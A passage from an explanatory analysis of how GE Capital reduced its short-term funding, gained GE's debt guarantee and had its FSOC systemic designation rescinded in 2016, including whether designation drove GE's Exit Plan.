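Both sets of figures for unsecured long-term debt are correct, but the larger figures include bonds due within a year, while the smaller ones, which GE Capital produced, exclude them. At the end of 2012 GE Capital had $44 billion of these bonds, and subtracting that from $269 billion gives $225 billion. In 2016 it had $43 billion, and subtracting that leaves $116 billion rather than $113 billion. The remaining $3 billion difference probably comes from slightly different dates and reporting rules, since one set of figures comes from GE's accounts for investors and the other from reports to the Federal Reserve.

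The distinction matters because a 20-year bond in its last year has to be repaid soon, just like short-term debt. The Council's measure of short-term funding does not include these bonds either, and GE Capital owed about as much on them in 2016 as in 2012. With them included, the debt that lenders could have demanded within a year fell 60%, from $142 billion to $57 billion. That is still a large drop, but much smaller than the 86% drop without them.

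GE Capital may itself have added to the 2016 figure. Its bond swap of September 2015 offered investors, among other choices, a six-month note. The Council recorded that $16.4 billion of long-term debt matured on 15 April 2016, and much of this was probably those notes. Smaller amounts fell due after that, averaging about $15 billion a year through 2019.

### Could GE Capital have paid its debts for a year?

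One way to see the effect of these changes is to compare how much of its maturing funding GE Capital could have repaid from liquid assets in 2012 and in 2016 if, again, nobody had renewed any funding for a year. Liquid assets here are cash, very short-term loans secured on safe collateral, and US government and agency debt.

At the end of 2012:

- debts due within a year: $98 billion of short-term funding + $44 billion of long-term debt = $142 billion
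- liquid assets: $57 billion
- cover: 57 ÷ 142 = about 0.40

In 2016:

- debts due within a year: $14 billion + $43 billion = $57 billion
- liquid assets: $77 billion
- cover: 77 ÷ 57 = about 1.35

This ratio is calculated from the Council's figures; neither the Council nor GE published it. In 2012 GE Capital could have paid 40 cents of every dollar due within the year. In 2016 it could have paid the full amount and had $20 billion left, enough to pay the following year's bonds, about $15 billion, without borrowing.

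Most of the improvement in the ratio came from GE Capital owing less. If it had cut its debts but kept liquid assets at the 2012 level of $57 billion, the ratio would have been exactly 1. The extra $20 billion of cash and government debt accounts for the rest of the rise, from 1 to 1.35.

Lenders normally operate with a cover below 1 because most of their own lenders renew, so GE Capital's cover of 0.40 in 2012 did not mean that it was about to fail. Its $57 billion was enough to repay all $43 billion of its commercial paper if only those investors had left. It would have run short if depositors and bondholders had also wanted their money and nobody had replaced them, which is less likely but closer to what the Council assumed.

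The 2016 ratio may also overstate how easily GE Capital could have paid its debts. GE and GE Capital together held $75.1 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of March 2016, but $52.9 billion of it was outside the United States, and GE warned that bringing it home could mean paying more US tax.

GE put GE Capital's liquidity at $105.8 billion, well above the Council's figure of $77 billion. GE's total included $26.1 billion of cash in businesses that GE was selling or had already decided to leave. GE Capital probably needed some of that cash for the deposits it was about to transfer to Goldman Sachs, so the Council's figure is safer to use.

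Regulators use a similar test over a much shorter period. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a company's easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of severe stress. GE Capital first had to meet this requirement in January 2016, when the minimum was 90%. It reported 251%. It published no figure for 2012, so this ratio cannot show how much had changed since then.

### GE's guarantee and takeover of the debt

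GE Capital owed far less by 2016. Its creditors also had a new reason not to worry about the remaining debt, because GE had promised, in two steps, to pay it.

Before April 2015, GE had an agreement to make "income maintenance payments" to GE Capital in certain circumstances. These payments would have benefited GE Capital's creditors only indirectly.

On 10 April 2015, the day it announced the Exit Plan, GE replaced this agreement with a full and unconditional guarantee, which required GE to pay the interest or principal on the covered debt if GE Capital did not. The guarantee covered GE Capital's tradable long-term debt and commercial paper, which GE put at about $210 billion in all, but not its deposits. The timing made sense for bondholders, who had lent to a company with about half a trillion dollars of assets and now learned that GE would sell most of them.

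In the merger of 2 December 2015, GE took over $87.7 billion of GECC's notes and $4.9 billion of its commercial paper. GE now owed this money to investors directly, whereas before it had guaranteed GE Capital's debt to them.

The change also mattered to people who had bought or sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a named company fails to repay its debts. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *General Electric Capital Corporation* (2016) lists the merger as a succession of GE to GE Capital's debts. A succession can change which company a swap refers to, in which case a buyer of protection against a default by GE Capital would then have protection against a default by GE.

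GE Capital still bore the cost of these debts, through the $74 billion it owed its parent for servicing them.

Suppose that in 2010 an investor bought a $1,000 GE Capital bond due in 2020.

1. Until April 2015, GE Capital owed the investor $1,000.
2. From April 2015, GE Capital still owed the $1,000, but the investor could claim it from GE if GE Capital did not pay.
3. From December 2015, GE owed the investor $1,000, and GE Capital owed GE the money to pay it.

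If GE Capital had collapsed in 2016, this investor could still have claimed the full amount from GE. GE would then have had to recover what it could from GE Capital.

GE assumed only part of GE Capital's debt and guaranteed about $81.9 billion still owed by other companies in the group. Including the $73.6 billion of assumed debt still outstanding, GE had assumed or guaranteed about $155 billion, roughly 95% of GE Capital's approximately $164 billion in long-term debt and commercial paper.

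### One credit line from GE instead of 54 lenders

By March 2016 GE had also replaced GE Capital's $49 billion of emergency credit lines from 54 institutions with a single line of about $42 billion from GE itself. GE in turn had $41.8 billion of unused credit lines from 44 institutions, and GE Capital could call on that money unconditionally.

If GE Capital had needed cash in 2016, GE would have borrowed from the banks and passed the money on. The banks would have had a claim on GE rather than on GE Capital, but they would still have had to find the cash, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

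GE Capital had $57 billion of debts due within a year, so the $42 billion GE line alone would have left it $15 billion short. The gap came entirely from long-term debt about to mature, since the line was three times the $14 billion of short-term funding. By 6 May 2016 another $18.9 billion of notes had matured. That would have closed the gap by bringing the total down to about $38 billion, if no other debt had come within a year of maturity in the meantime.

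GE Capital's liquid assets and credit line together came to $119 billion, about twice what it owed within the year. In 2012, its liquid assets and credit lines were $36 billion less than what it owed within the year.

But the $42 billion was in GE's own credit lines. GE had promised to pass money from them on to GE Capital, though it might also have needed that money itself. Lines worth $24.5 billion ran for more than a year, and GE could extend $17.1 billion of the rest by two years. GE was already reviewing how much credit it would need once the Exit Plan was further along.

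### Whose risk creditors took

After these changes, most of GE Capital's lenders depended on GE for repayment. GE Capital argued that its distress would not, "on its own", cause any losses for its debt holders, and that this made a run much less likely. The argument is sound if GE was certain to pay, because investors run when they fear they will not be repaid.

The weak point is the phrase "on its own". If GE Capital had failed, GE would have had to pay about $155 billion of debt as it fell due and might have recovered only part of the money. GE had $9.3 billion of cash outside GE Capital at the end of March 2016. Adding its $41.8 billion of credit lines gives $51.1 billion, less than the $57 billion that GE Capital owed within a year. GE would have had time to sell assets or borrow more, and GE Capital had plenty of cash of its own. But a failure large enough to use up that cash would have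 put real pressure on GE too.

GE also relied on GE Capital for cash. In the first quarter of 2016, GE's cash from operating activities was $7.9 billion, of which $7.5 billion was dividends from GE Capital. GE spent $6.7 billion buying back shares in the same quarter. The quarter was not typical, because it fell in the middle of a huge sale, and GE expected to earn most of its money from industry. But GE had guaranteed GE Capital's debts, so anything that stopped the dividends would have weakened GE just as creditors turned to it for payment.

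## How the Council decided to remove the designation

On 31 March 2016, GE asked the Council to end GE Capital's designation, and the Council agreed on 28 June. The review took three months, but GE Capital had been discussing its plans with the regulators' staff for more than a year.

### The steps to the vote

At its first annual review of GE Capital, on 31 July 2014, the Financial Stability Oversight Council kept the designation, as staff had recommended. The Council gave no reasons in its minutes. It kept the designation again at a second review, before GE had completed most of its sales.

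In early 2015 GE Capital began meeting periodically with staff of the agencies on the Council. They discussed what the company intended to do and how far this could reduce the risks it posed. GE announced the Exit Plan that April, and in May GE Capital told the Federal Reserve that it expected to have made enough progress to seek rescission in 2016. The third review then went as follows:

- On 18 March 2016 the Council notified GE Capital that its annual review had begun and invited it to submit evidence.
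- On 31 March GE Capital sent its request for rescission. In the public announcement, GE (2016) said the company did not pose "any conceivable threat" to US financial stability.
- In April and May staff met the company and followed up with questions, which it answered in writing in May and June.
- On 21 June the members discussed the case.
- On 28 June they voted.

Staff also consulted three of GE Capital's regulators: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. Staff and the first two regulators went over the plan GE Capital had filed in December 2015 for winding itself up in a crisis.

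The Financial Stability Oversight Council met in closed session on 21 June. Mary Jo White, the SEC's chair, recused herself from the discussion of GE Capital, as she had in 2013. Two Treasury officials, Todd Cohen and Adam Nicoletti, presented the staff's analysis. They named five main changes: GE Capital had sold a large part of its assets, left several lines of business, changed its funding and reorganised its legal entities, and GE had guaranteed or taken over its debt. The staff recommended rescinding the designation. According to the minutes, the members then discussed the company's ability to understand why the Council had designated it, the changes it had made and its long engagement with the Council.

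The Council's closed session lasted 96 minutes and also covered Britain's upcoming referendum on leaving the European Union and new rules for insurers. Members spent only part of that time on GE Capital, so staff must have done most of the work beforehand.

Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary and the Council's chair, planned for members to vote the following week without meeting. Rescission needed two thirds of the ten voting members, or seven votes, and Lew's had to be one of them. White's recusal did not lower that number, so any three of the other nine members, or Lew alone, could have kept the designation in place.

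On 29 June, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016) reported that the Council had voted unanimously, with one member recused, to remove GE Capital's designation. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision showed that designation was "a two-way process". Financial markets had fallen after Britain voted on 23 June to leave the European Union, but the Council kept to its timetable.

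### A comparison with 2012

As in 2013, the Financial Stability Oversight Council assumed that GE Capital was close to insolvency or default and asked who else would suffer. In its public explanation, the Council wrote that annual reviews should focus on changes since the designation, because it had already made detailed findings then. It also considered the other legal standard, which concerns a company's size and activities rather than its distress, and found nothing to suggest that GE Capital met it.

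Focusing on changes saves the Council from repeating its work each year, but it also means that most of the published argument compares GE Capital in 2016 with GE Capital in 2012. A company can become much less dangerous and still meet the standard for designation, so deciding whether to remove the designation also requires some idea of how much danger is acceptable.

### Exposure

The main fear in 2013 was a run that began with GE Capital's commercial paper. By 2016 the number of money market funds holding that paper had fallen from 51 to none, and the Council concluded that GE Capital's distress could no longer cause a fund to break the buck.

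The finding that money market funds did not hold GE Capital's commercial paper is the firmest in the review, because a fund cannot lose money on paper it does not hold. But it covers only paper that GE Capital issued. Funds that held paper issued by GE itself could still have lost money if GE Capital's failure had been large enough to damage its parent. The Council published nothing about who held GE's paper.

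The world's most systemically important banks also became less exposed to GE Capital. GE put their total exposure at $19 billion in 2012 and $5 billion in 2016. There were about 30 such banks, so the average exposure in 2016 was under $200 million, which is small for a bank of that size.

That figure seems to exclude promises to lend, though. GE Capital's $49 billion of credit lines in 2012 would be hard to fit into a $19 billion total, even if some of the lenders were smaller banks. By 2016 the banks no longer had a direct commitment to GE Capital, but about $42 billion of lending could still reach it through GE, much more than the $14 billion drop in the exposure that GE measured.

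The Council relied heavily on GE's promise to pay GE Capital's debts. It acknowledged that the promise would help less if GE was in distress at the same time. But it thought GE Capital had become less likely to cause such distress, because it was a smaller part of the group and used much less short-term funding.

GE Capital also owed less to holders of its long-term debt, and GE said GE Capital did not plan to add to its debt for the next four years. The Council regarded the end of US deposits and the fall in securitisation as further reductions in exposure.

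The Council then returned to its 2013 concern that in a panic investors might pull back from many banks and funds because they could not tell which ones had lent to GE Capital. It thought this was now much less likely because, as it had already explained, GE Capital was smaller, its funding was more stable, large banks were less exposed to it and GE guaranteed its debts. Those reasons make sense, but fear of hidden losses is hard to measure, and the Council gave no figure for it.

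### Forced sales of assets

Two changes had reduced the risk that GE Capital would have to sell assets quickly and push down the price of similar assets at large banks. It had fewer debts that could force it to sell, with short-term funding down from 18% of its total assets to 5%. Its assets had also changed, according to the Council's figures.

| GE Capital's assets | End of 2012 ($ billion) | 2016 ($ billion) | Change |
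|---|---|---|---|
| All loans and leases | 277 | 72 | −74% |
| Loans to consumers | 72 | 4 | −95% |
| Loans against property | 72 | 17 | −77% |
| Other business loans | 101 | 35 | −66% |
| Commercial property it owned | 22 | 0 | −100% |
| Investment securities | 54 | 60 | +11% |
| Cash and other highly liquid assets | 57 | 77 | +35% |

The rows overlap. The first row includes the loans to consumers, against property and to businesses, and some government debt counts as both investment securities and highly liquid assets.

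Loans and leases, which were among GE Capital's hardest assets to sell, fell the most. The remaining assets were largely in aircraft, energy and healthcare, where large banks had lent less, so a quick sale would do less damage to the banks' holdings. But specialised assets may have fewer buyers, so GE Capital might have had to accept lower prices.

GE Capital had not reduced its riskier securities much. Bonds backed by commercial mortgages and other loans fell from $9 billion to $8 billion, and other US debt, including corporate bonds, from $24 billion to $23 billion. This did not worry the Council, because GE Capital's holdings had shrunk relative to the markets for these bonds, and because most of its corporate bonds and commercial mortgage bonds belonged to its old insurance business. Those bonds supported insurance claims, so GE Capital could not sell them to pay its other debts.

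The Council also noted that GE Capital's liquid assets more than covered its debt due within a year, but cautioned that a company in distress might already have too little cash to pay what it owed. In that case GE Capital could draw on its credit line from GE, though the line would not have covered the full amount. The Council therefore concluded only that forced sales had become much less likely.

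### The loss of a lender

By 2016 GE Capital had stopped lending to US consumers and to the small businesses it had served through retail programmes. Loans to US businesses had fallen from $57 billion to $12 billion. The Council decided that the risk of borrowers losing an important lender had "substantially declined".

The Council's analysis of this channel was the shortest of the three. It had given this risk less weight than the others in 2013, so it had less to explain. GE reported that it had no US consumer or small-business customers, but gave no new figure for the 243,000 US commercial customers it had in 2012. Some of them must have remained, since GE Capital still had about $50 billion of US assets besides cash and insurance. GE argued that other companies could easily take over the work of GE Capital's businesses, but the Council did not publish its own assessment of who could replace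 them.

### The risks that remained

The Council did not claim that GE Capital had become harmless. It named four remaining problems:

- GE Capital could still draw on its credit line from GE, which might then have to borrow from its own lenders and strain them during a crisis.
- GE Capital's remaining loans and leases were large and hard to sell quickly, so a rushed sale could still push prices down.
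- It was still one of the leading aircraft lessors.
- It was a complex company with businesses in many countries, which could make a quick and orderly bankruptcy difficult.

The notional value of GE Capital's derivatives had hardly changed. GE put it at $303 billion in 2012 and $299 billion in 2016. Notional value is the amount on which the parties calculate their payments. Two companies might swap fixed for variable interest on $100 million, for example, without ever exchanging the $100 million itself. If one company failed, the other's loss would usually be a small fraction of the notional value.

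The total therefore makes GE Capital's derivatives look more dangerous than they were. But as the company halved in size, its derivatives went from about 55% of its assets to about 113%. One likely reason they didn't shrink with the company is that GE Capital still had a lot of long-term debt, and companies use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates and currencies on their debt.

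In 2013 the Council considered GE Capital's part in the derivatives market small. In 2016 it said the risk had fallen "to some extent" because more of the contracts went through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both, so if one fails, the other is still likely to get paid. The explanation is reasonable, but the Council did not publish the notional figures or say how many contracts went through clearing houses.

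Removing the designation also ended the Federal Reserve's supervision of GE Capital, and no other US regulator supervised the group as a whole. The Kansas Insurance Department still oversaw its American insurance business. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority supervised the companies outside the US, but this would continue only while GE Capital had British banking assets or a bank elsewhere in the European Union. GE planned to sell its remaining foreign banks.

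Existing regulation is one of the ten factors the Council has to consider. Without the designation, the Federal Reserve would still have supervised GE Capital in 2013, but by 2016 no US regulator would have supervised the whole group. On this factor alone, the case for designation was arguably stronger in 2016 than in 2013. The Council described this change but didn't explain how much weight it gave the change. It may have reasoned that supervision matters less when a company is less dangerous.

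The loss of supervision also affects what regulators can learn later. The Council took several of its figures from GE Capital's reports to the Federal Reserve, and GE Capital had already stopped filing its own reports with the SEC in December 2015. The Council could designate the company again if it became more dangerous, but would probably have less information to judge whether it had.

### No published threshold

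The Council never said how low GE Capital's short-term funding or assets had to go. Its guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) contains six standard thresholds, which it uses to decide which companies to examine more closely. One of them is $20 billion of total debt, which covers loans and bonds of any maturity, according to staff guidance from the Council (FSOC). GE Capital still had $159 billion of long-term debt, about eight times as much, shortly before the Council removed its designation. The Council therefore did not require GE Capital to fall below the thresholds it used to select companies for closer examination.

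There are good reasons not to publish an exit threshold. Lenders, insurers and asset managers can cause harm in different ways, so one number would suit few of them. Companies might also aim to finish just below the threshold, or reduce their borrowing only on reporting dates. In early 2016, GE repaid most of its commercial paper before the quarter ended, which shows how easily this could happen.

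The drawback is that other companies cannot tell how much they need to change. Republicans in Congress had complained that designated companies had no guide to getting the designation removed. ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) quoted Ryan Schoen, an analyst at the research firm Washington Analysis, who thought the decision answered much of that criticism. The advocacy group Better Markets went further in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), calling the decision proof that the Dodd-Frank Act was working as designed.

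The decision proves that a company can get its designation removed, but it is much less useful as a guide to how. In *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC*, written the same week, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, described GE Capital's route as "radical surgery" and asked whether something less dramatic would be enough for another company. The two companies still designated, AIG and Prudential, were insurers, with businesses very different from GE Capital's.

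GE Capital had more information than the public did because the Council had explained its concerns to the company in 2013 and Council staff had been meeting with it since early 2015. Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric* (2016) reports that GE worked with staff to make sure its changes would lead the Council to rescind the designation. The Council's own account mentions discussions of the company's plans and their possible effects, but no promise about the outcome.

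The test can also change between a company's designation and its exit. In 2023 the Council adopted new guidance and moved its method for analysing risk into a separate document. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) pointed out that the Council can change that document without asking for public comment. FSOC (2026) has since proposed replacing all of the 2023 guidance. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, the proposal would largely bring back the Council's 2019 approach and require it to weigh costs against benefits before designating a company. A company that set out to copy GE Capital today might be judged by different criteria by the time it finished.

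### GE's figures and the confidential analysis

The Council took most of the numbers in its public explanation from a six-page summary that GE had released in support of its own request. That includes every figure in the table at the end. The Council said it did this because it had to leave out confidential information.

GE Capital based its figures largely on its reports to the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the company for years and sat on the Council, so regulators could have spotted a serious error. A greater danger is that a company asking for release from designation will choose the measures on which it has improved.

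The Council did not simply reprint everything that GE offered. Four measures from GE's summary do not appear anywhere in the Council's explanation:

- GE Capital's capital ratio
- its ratio of liquid assets to expected cash losses in a 30-day crisis
- the dollar amount of large banks' exposure
- the notional value of its derivatives

The first three would have helped GE's case, while the derivatives figure would have weakened it, so the choice does not look slanted in GE's favour.

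The Council gave GE Capital a fuller explanation, which remains confidential because it includes details of the company's investments and its partners in derivatives contracts that the law requires the Council to protect. The confidential version may contain the evidence outsiders would most like to see, such as who held the last $5 billion of commercial paper, or how far prices might fall if GE Capital had to sell its aircraft loans. Without it, outsiders can't check how the Council concluded that GE Capital was no longer a threat, rather than just much less dangerous.

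### The missing capital ratio

GE reported that GE Capital's main capital ratio had risen from 9.5% to 14.5%. The ratio is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses divided by the company's assets, with risky assets counted more heavily than safe ones. A higher ratio means a lender can lose more before it becomes insolvent. The Council did not mention this increase, which is odd because it looks like strong evidence for GE.

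The Council gave no reason for the omission, but its assumption of distress probably explains much of it. A capital ratio mainly measures how far a company is from insolvency. If regulators assume that the company is nearly insolvent, they assume that much of its capital is already gone, so GE Capital's 14.5% would be of little use in judging how much harm its failure could cause.

This explanation has two problems. First, a company can also be in distress because it has run out of cash, even though its assets are worth more than its debts. Capital still matters then, because creditors are likely to recover more when the company has more of it. Second, the law requires the Council to consider leverage, which is closely related to capital. The Council said it had considered all ten factors, but it did not publicly discuss GE Capital's leverage.

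The Council was not entirely consistent either. It counted GE Capital's $77 billion of liquid assets in the company's favour, while warning that they might not be enough, even though a company in distress may have used up its cash as well as its capital. If a reserve of cash can reduce the damage from a failure, a reserve of capital can too.

The ratio was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose a lender has $100 million of loans, which all count in full, and $10 million of capital. Its ratio is 10%. It then sells $30 million of the loans and buys US government debt, which counts as zero. The ratio rises to 14.3% (10 ÷ 70), although the lender has raised no capital and still has $100 million of assets.

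According to the Council's figures, GE Capital's assets exceeded its liabilities by $83 billion in 2012, about 15% of total assets, and by $38 billion in 2016, about 14%. By this measure, it had no more capital per dollar of assets in 2016 than in 2012. Its regulatory capital ratio probably rose because it held more cash and government debt, fewer loans, and less goodwill, which regulators do not count as capital.

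When the Council announced its decision, GE confirmed that GE Capital would pay its parent $18 billion in dividends that year. If the Council had relied on the capital ratio, it would have been counting on capital that GE planned to withdraw and that the Federal Reserve could no longer protect.

The Council would have had more reason to discuss capital if it had estimated how likely GE Capital was to fail. In March 2016, a federal judge had overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly on the question of how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. Davis Polk noted that this part of the ruling was based in part on the Council's guidance at the time.

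The Council assumed that GE Capital was in distress but did not assume the same of GE, whose guarantee was central to the case for removing the designation. GE Capital had $77 billion of liquid assets, and it seems unlikely that it would come close to default while GE, which depended on it for dividends and owed much of its debt, stayed healthy. The same crisis would probably hit both, as in early 2009, when GE lost its top credit rating and cut its dividend. The Council said only that distress at GE Capital had become less likely to damage GE seriously. That may have been true by 2016, but it depends on how strong GE was, which the Council did not examine in public.

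### Which change mattered most

The Council did not rank the changes or say whether any of them would have been enough alone. Its decisions in earlier years give some idea of where the threshold might have been. At the end of 2014 GE Capital had $501 billion of assets, 9% less than in 2012, and by the following April it had cut its commercial paper from $43 billion to $25 billion. Those changes did not end the designation. The Council removed it in June 2016, when GE Capital had $265 billion of assets and $5 billion of commercial paper. So the threshold lay somewhere in the wide range between those two points.

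The Council removed the designation before GE had finished its Exit Plan. GE expected GE Capital's assets to fall to $199 billion by the end of 2016, and they were still $66 billion above that when the Council acted. Partly completing the plan was therefore enough, though GE's commitment to finish the sales may have reassured the members.

Changing the funding was probably essential, because both the run and the forced sales that the Council feared would have begun with short-term debt. If GE Capital had halved in size but kept the same mix of funding, it would still have had about $21 billion of commercial paper, roughly what it had in April 2015, when it was still designated. Money market funds would probably still have held some of it. Hughes Hubbard took a similar view, that it matters how a company's shrinking reduces the threat, not only how much it shrinks.

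More stable funding without large asset sales would probably not have been enough either. If GE Capital had replaced its commercial paper with long-term bonds and kept all $549 billion of its assets, the danger of a sudden run would have been much lower. But banks and other investors would have held even more of its bonds, and tens of millions of consumers would still have relied on it for credit. GE Capital would also have struggled to replace so much short-term debt at a reasonable price. In practice, it used cash from the sales to repay the debt.

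GE's guarantee probably helped a great deal, because the Council repeatedly cited it when explaining why creditors were safer. But a guarantee moves the risk to the company that gives it. If GE had guaranteed the debts and changed nothing else, the Council would have had to ask whether GE could rescue a finance company with half a trillion dollars in assets. The new legal structure seems to have mattered least, because the Council welcomed it but still described GE Capital as complex.

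Synchrony is the hardest case to judge. If GE had kept this business, which had about $87 billion of assets and $41 billion of deposits, and made all its other changes, GE Capital would have had roughly $350 billion of assets. Its short-term funding by the Council's measure would have been about $55 billion, down 44% since 2012 instead of 86%. But most of the extra funding would have been deposits at an insured US bank, and insured depositors have far less reason to run than money market funds do. The Council's measure counts deposits and commercial paper as if they were equally risky.

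GE could therefore have argued that it had dealt with the main danger without giving up its largest US consumer business. The Council might have replied that GE Capital was still one of the country's biggest credit card lenders and owned a large bank. GE never tested that argument, because it had started separating Synchrony in 2014, before it announced the Exit Plan.

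## Whether designation caused GE to shrink GE Capital

Designation probably helped bring about the sale of most of GE Capital that GE announced in April 2015, mainly because staying designated was about to become expensive. GE said it wanted to end the designation, which was removed in 2016, but it also had other reasons to sell. It had been shrinking GE Capital on a much smaller scale since 2008, and designation seems to have had little effect on that earlier shrinking.

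### What designation would have cost

For two years after the July 2013 vote, designation changed little at GE Capital. The Federal Reserve began a new programme of examinations, but it was already supervising the company. GE Capital also had to file a plan for winding itself up in a crisis. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the stricter rules that the law requires for designated companies.

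The Federal Reserve proposed rules for GE Capital in November 2014 and published them on 3 December. In the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, it explained that GE Capital should face rules similar to those for a banking group of similar size because its activities and risks were much alike. The proposal covered minimum capital, liquid assets, risk management, yearly capital plans and stress tests. A capital plan sets out where a company expects to get its capital and how it will use it, for example to pay dividends. In a stress test, a lender estimates its losses in an imagined severe recession and checks whether it would still have enough capital afterwards.

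The Federal Reserve also wanted rules to address GE's ownership of GE Capital. They would require at least two of GE Capital's directors to be independent of GE's management and board, and require GE Capital to do business with the rest of GE on market terms.

In February 2015 GE Capital asked for an extra year to prepare its capital plans and objected to standards written for the largest banks. GE then announced the Exit Plan, and in May Sherin asked the Federal Reserve not to finalise any rules before January 2018. He argued that GE Capital would otherwise spend 2016 building systems for types of assets it expected to sell by the end of 2017. The Federal Reserve would have no legal basis for the rules if the Council removed the designation first, and it could still impose them if GE failed to carry out its plan.

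The Federal Reserve issued its order without waiting for GE to finish its sales, but it gave GE Capital much of the delay it wanted. In *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards to General Electric Capital*, Tarullo (2015) sent the other governors a staff memorandum that recommended an order in two stages. Basic rules on capital, liquidity and reporting would start in January 2016, and the rest would start in January 2018 unless the Council had ended the designation by then. When the governors adopted the order on 20 July, Tarullo said nobody could be sure that GE would finish its sales or that the Council would release the company.

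| Subject | Proposal of late 2014 | What GE Capital asked for | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity ratio | Monthly calculation, then daily from July 2016 | Monthly until 2018 | Monthly until 2018 |
| Extra leverage minimum | 5% | None | 4%, from 2018 |
| First capital plan | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 |
| First stress tests | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Independent directors | At least two, independent of GE's board and management | Keep its existing oversight | A majority independent of management, from 2018 |
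| Dealings with GE | Market terms | Market terms for new deals only | Market terms for new deals and all outstanding loans, from 2018 |

GE Capital lost some arguments. For instance, it wanted to count its deposits at other banks as liquid assets, but the staff refused because many banks could run short of cash in the same crisis.

The minimum ratios would not have hurt GE Capital much. From 2016 it needed common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, worth at least 7% of its risk-weighted assets, including a required buffer. The lower of the two ratios GE reported for it, 9.5%, was already above that. The extra leverage minimum of 4% would have required about $19 billion of capital on the $482 billion of assets it had in March 2015. At the end of 2012, its assets exceeded its liabilities by $83 billion. According to the staff memorandum, GE Capital had also largely put the first-stage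 rules into practice already.

The order did not require GE to sell a business or repay its commercial paper. The Council's main worry about GE Capital was its short-term debt. The law lets the Federal Reserve limit such debt at designated companies, but the Federal Reserve did not propose a limit.

Staff was one of the larger costs, which were harder to see in a ratio. The Financial Times reported that GE Capital had begun hiring large numbers of risk managers and financial modellers to prepare for the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. *GE Capital after the Crisis*, a Harvard teaching case by Scharfstein, Coates and Dionne (2017), describes Sherin with two secret analyses on his desk. Project Beacon was a proposal to hand most of GE Capital to GE's shareholders as a separate company, and Project Hubble was a proposal to sell it in parts. A third document described what would happen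 if GE kept the business, including a "massive build-up" of regulatory and compliance staff. The Exit Plan was close to Project Hubble.

GE also stood to lose some control over cash, because it was counting on about $35 billion of dividends from GE Capital, and annual capital plans would have opened those payments to formal review. The rule on market terms could also have cost GE money, but the Federal Reserve's staff pointed out that it would be expensive only if GE Capital was subsidising GE's other businesses by giving them better terms than the market would.

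These costs are hard to compare with the cost of leaving because Sherin called the extra expense of full capital planning "material" but gave no figure. Levine and Macey, in *Dodd-Frank Is a Pigouvian Regulation*, a 2018 article in the Yale Law Journal, cite analysts who expected an insurer released from designation in 2017 to save $100 million to $150 million a year in compliance costs. Even if GE Capital's compliance costs were ten times the higher figure, or $1.5 billion a year, GE would have needed four years of savings to recover the roughly $6 billion in cash it expected the exit to cost, and about 15 years to recover the full $23 billion charge. Compliance costs alone are therefore a weak explanation for selling most of GE Capital.

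Designation might even have benefited GE Capital. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, noted that investors and customers might prefer a designated company because they expect the government not to let it fail. *Regulation by Threat*, a 2017 law review article by Schwarcz and Zaring, describes a lawsuit in which a competitor of GE made a similar claim. The court dismissed the claim because the competitor had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether designation had helped GE. If designation did benefit GE Capital, GE did not think the benefit was worth keeping.

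### GE's reasons for selling

The main reasons GE gave for the Exit Plan were weak returns and a good market for selling, and neither referred to the Council. Sherin added that the public sale of Synchrony shares and other recent exits had shown that GE's financial businesses could be worth more to other owners.

Weak returns and designation are hard to separate as causes, because regulation can lower returns. Suppose a lender earns $1.20 after tax on every $100 of loans. If shareholders provide $10 of that $100, they earn 12%. If regulators or nervous creditors make the lender use $14 of shareholders' money instead, the return falls to about 8.6%, before counting the interest it saves by borrowing less. So a company that says its returns are too low may be describing the effect of regulation without naming it.

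Regulation was probably only part of the reason GE shrank GE Capital. GE had lost its top credit rating in 2009, which made its borrowing less attractive to investors, and banks could fund similar loans with insured deposits. GE Capital would have faced both problems even if the Council had never existed. It already held more capital than the new minimums required, so the rules themselves would have lowered its returns less than this example suggests. A stress test could have led the Federal Reserve to expect more capital, but GE Capital never reached that stage.

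The market for financial assets helps to explain why GE sold in 2015, but not why it wanted to leave finance. In Euromoney's *Financial institutions*, analysts at Barclays called the sale a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" for buyers, who could get good assets at fair prices. Blackstone and Wells Fargo reportedly agreed to the first large deals in only six weeks. Many other owners of financial businesses could have sold in the same market, but few sold nearly everything.

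The Synchrony sale is better evidence that GE had a motive other than designation. GE sold shares in Synchrony in the summer of 2014, months before the Federal Reserve proposed its rules for GE Capital. But GE filed for the sale in March 2014, eight months after the designation, and it could not have escaped Federal Reserve supervision while it owned Synchrony's savings bank.

GE also had its shareholders to consider. ThinkAdvisor reported that investors had come to see GE as a risky financial stock rather than a maker of engines and turbines. GE's share price rose 10.8% when it announced the plan. Levine and Macey report that the company's market value grew by $50 billion between the announcement and the end of the designation, while the wider stock market stayed flat.

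Levine and Macey describe this increase as a benefit of escaping the Federal Reserve's oversight, but other causes probably explain much of it. GE announced a $50 billion share buyback and a return to industrial business on the same day as the sale. The gain also equals about 60% of GE Capital's equity at the end of 2012, which would be an enormous cost for rules that GE Capital could mostly meet. The $50 billion gain probably reflects investors' view of the whole plan.

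In his letter to the Federal Reserve, Sherin called the plan a "voluntary, market-driven divestiture". This is accurate in that no regulator had ordered the sales. But he was asking the regulator for a delay, and in the same letter he said that GE Capital would seek release from designation in 2016. GE also said in its announcement that it had already discussed the plan with its regulators and the Council's staff.

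### The case for designation as the cause

Many observers credited designation with causing GE to shrink GE Capital. Euromoney called the chance to shed the designation "a big motivation". Peter Eavis of the New York Times, quoted in The Week's press round-up *The end of GE Capital*, thought the decision to regulate GE like a bank had led directly to GE's decision to slim down. The economist Paul Krugman took GE's decision as evidence that the Dodd-Frank Act was doing some good.

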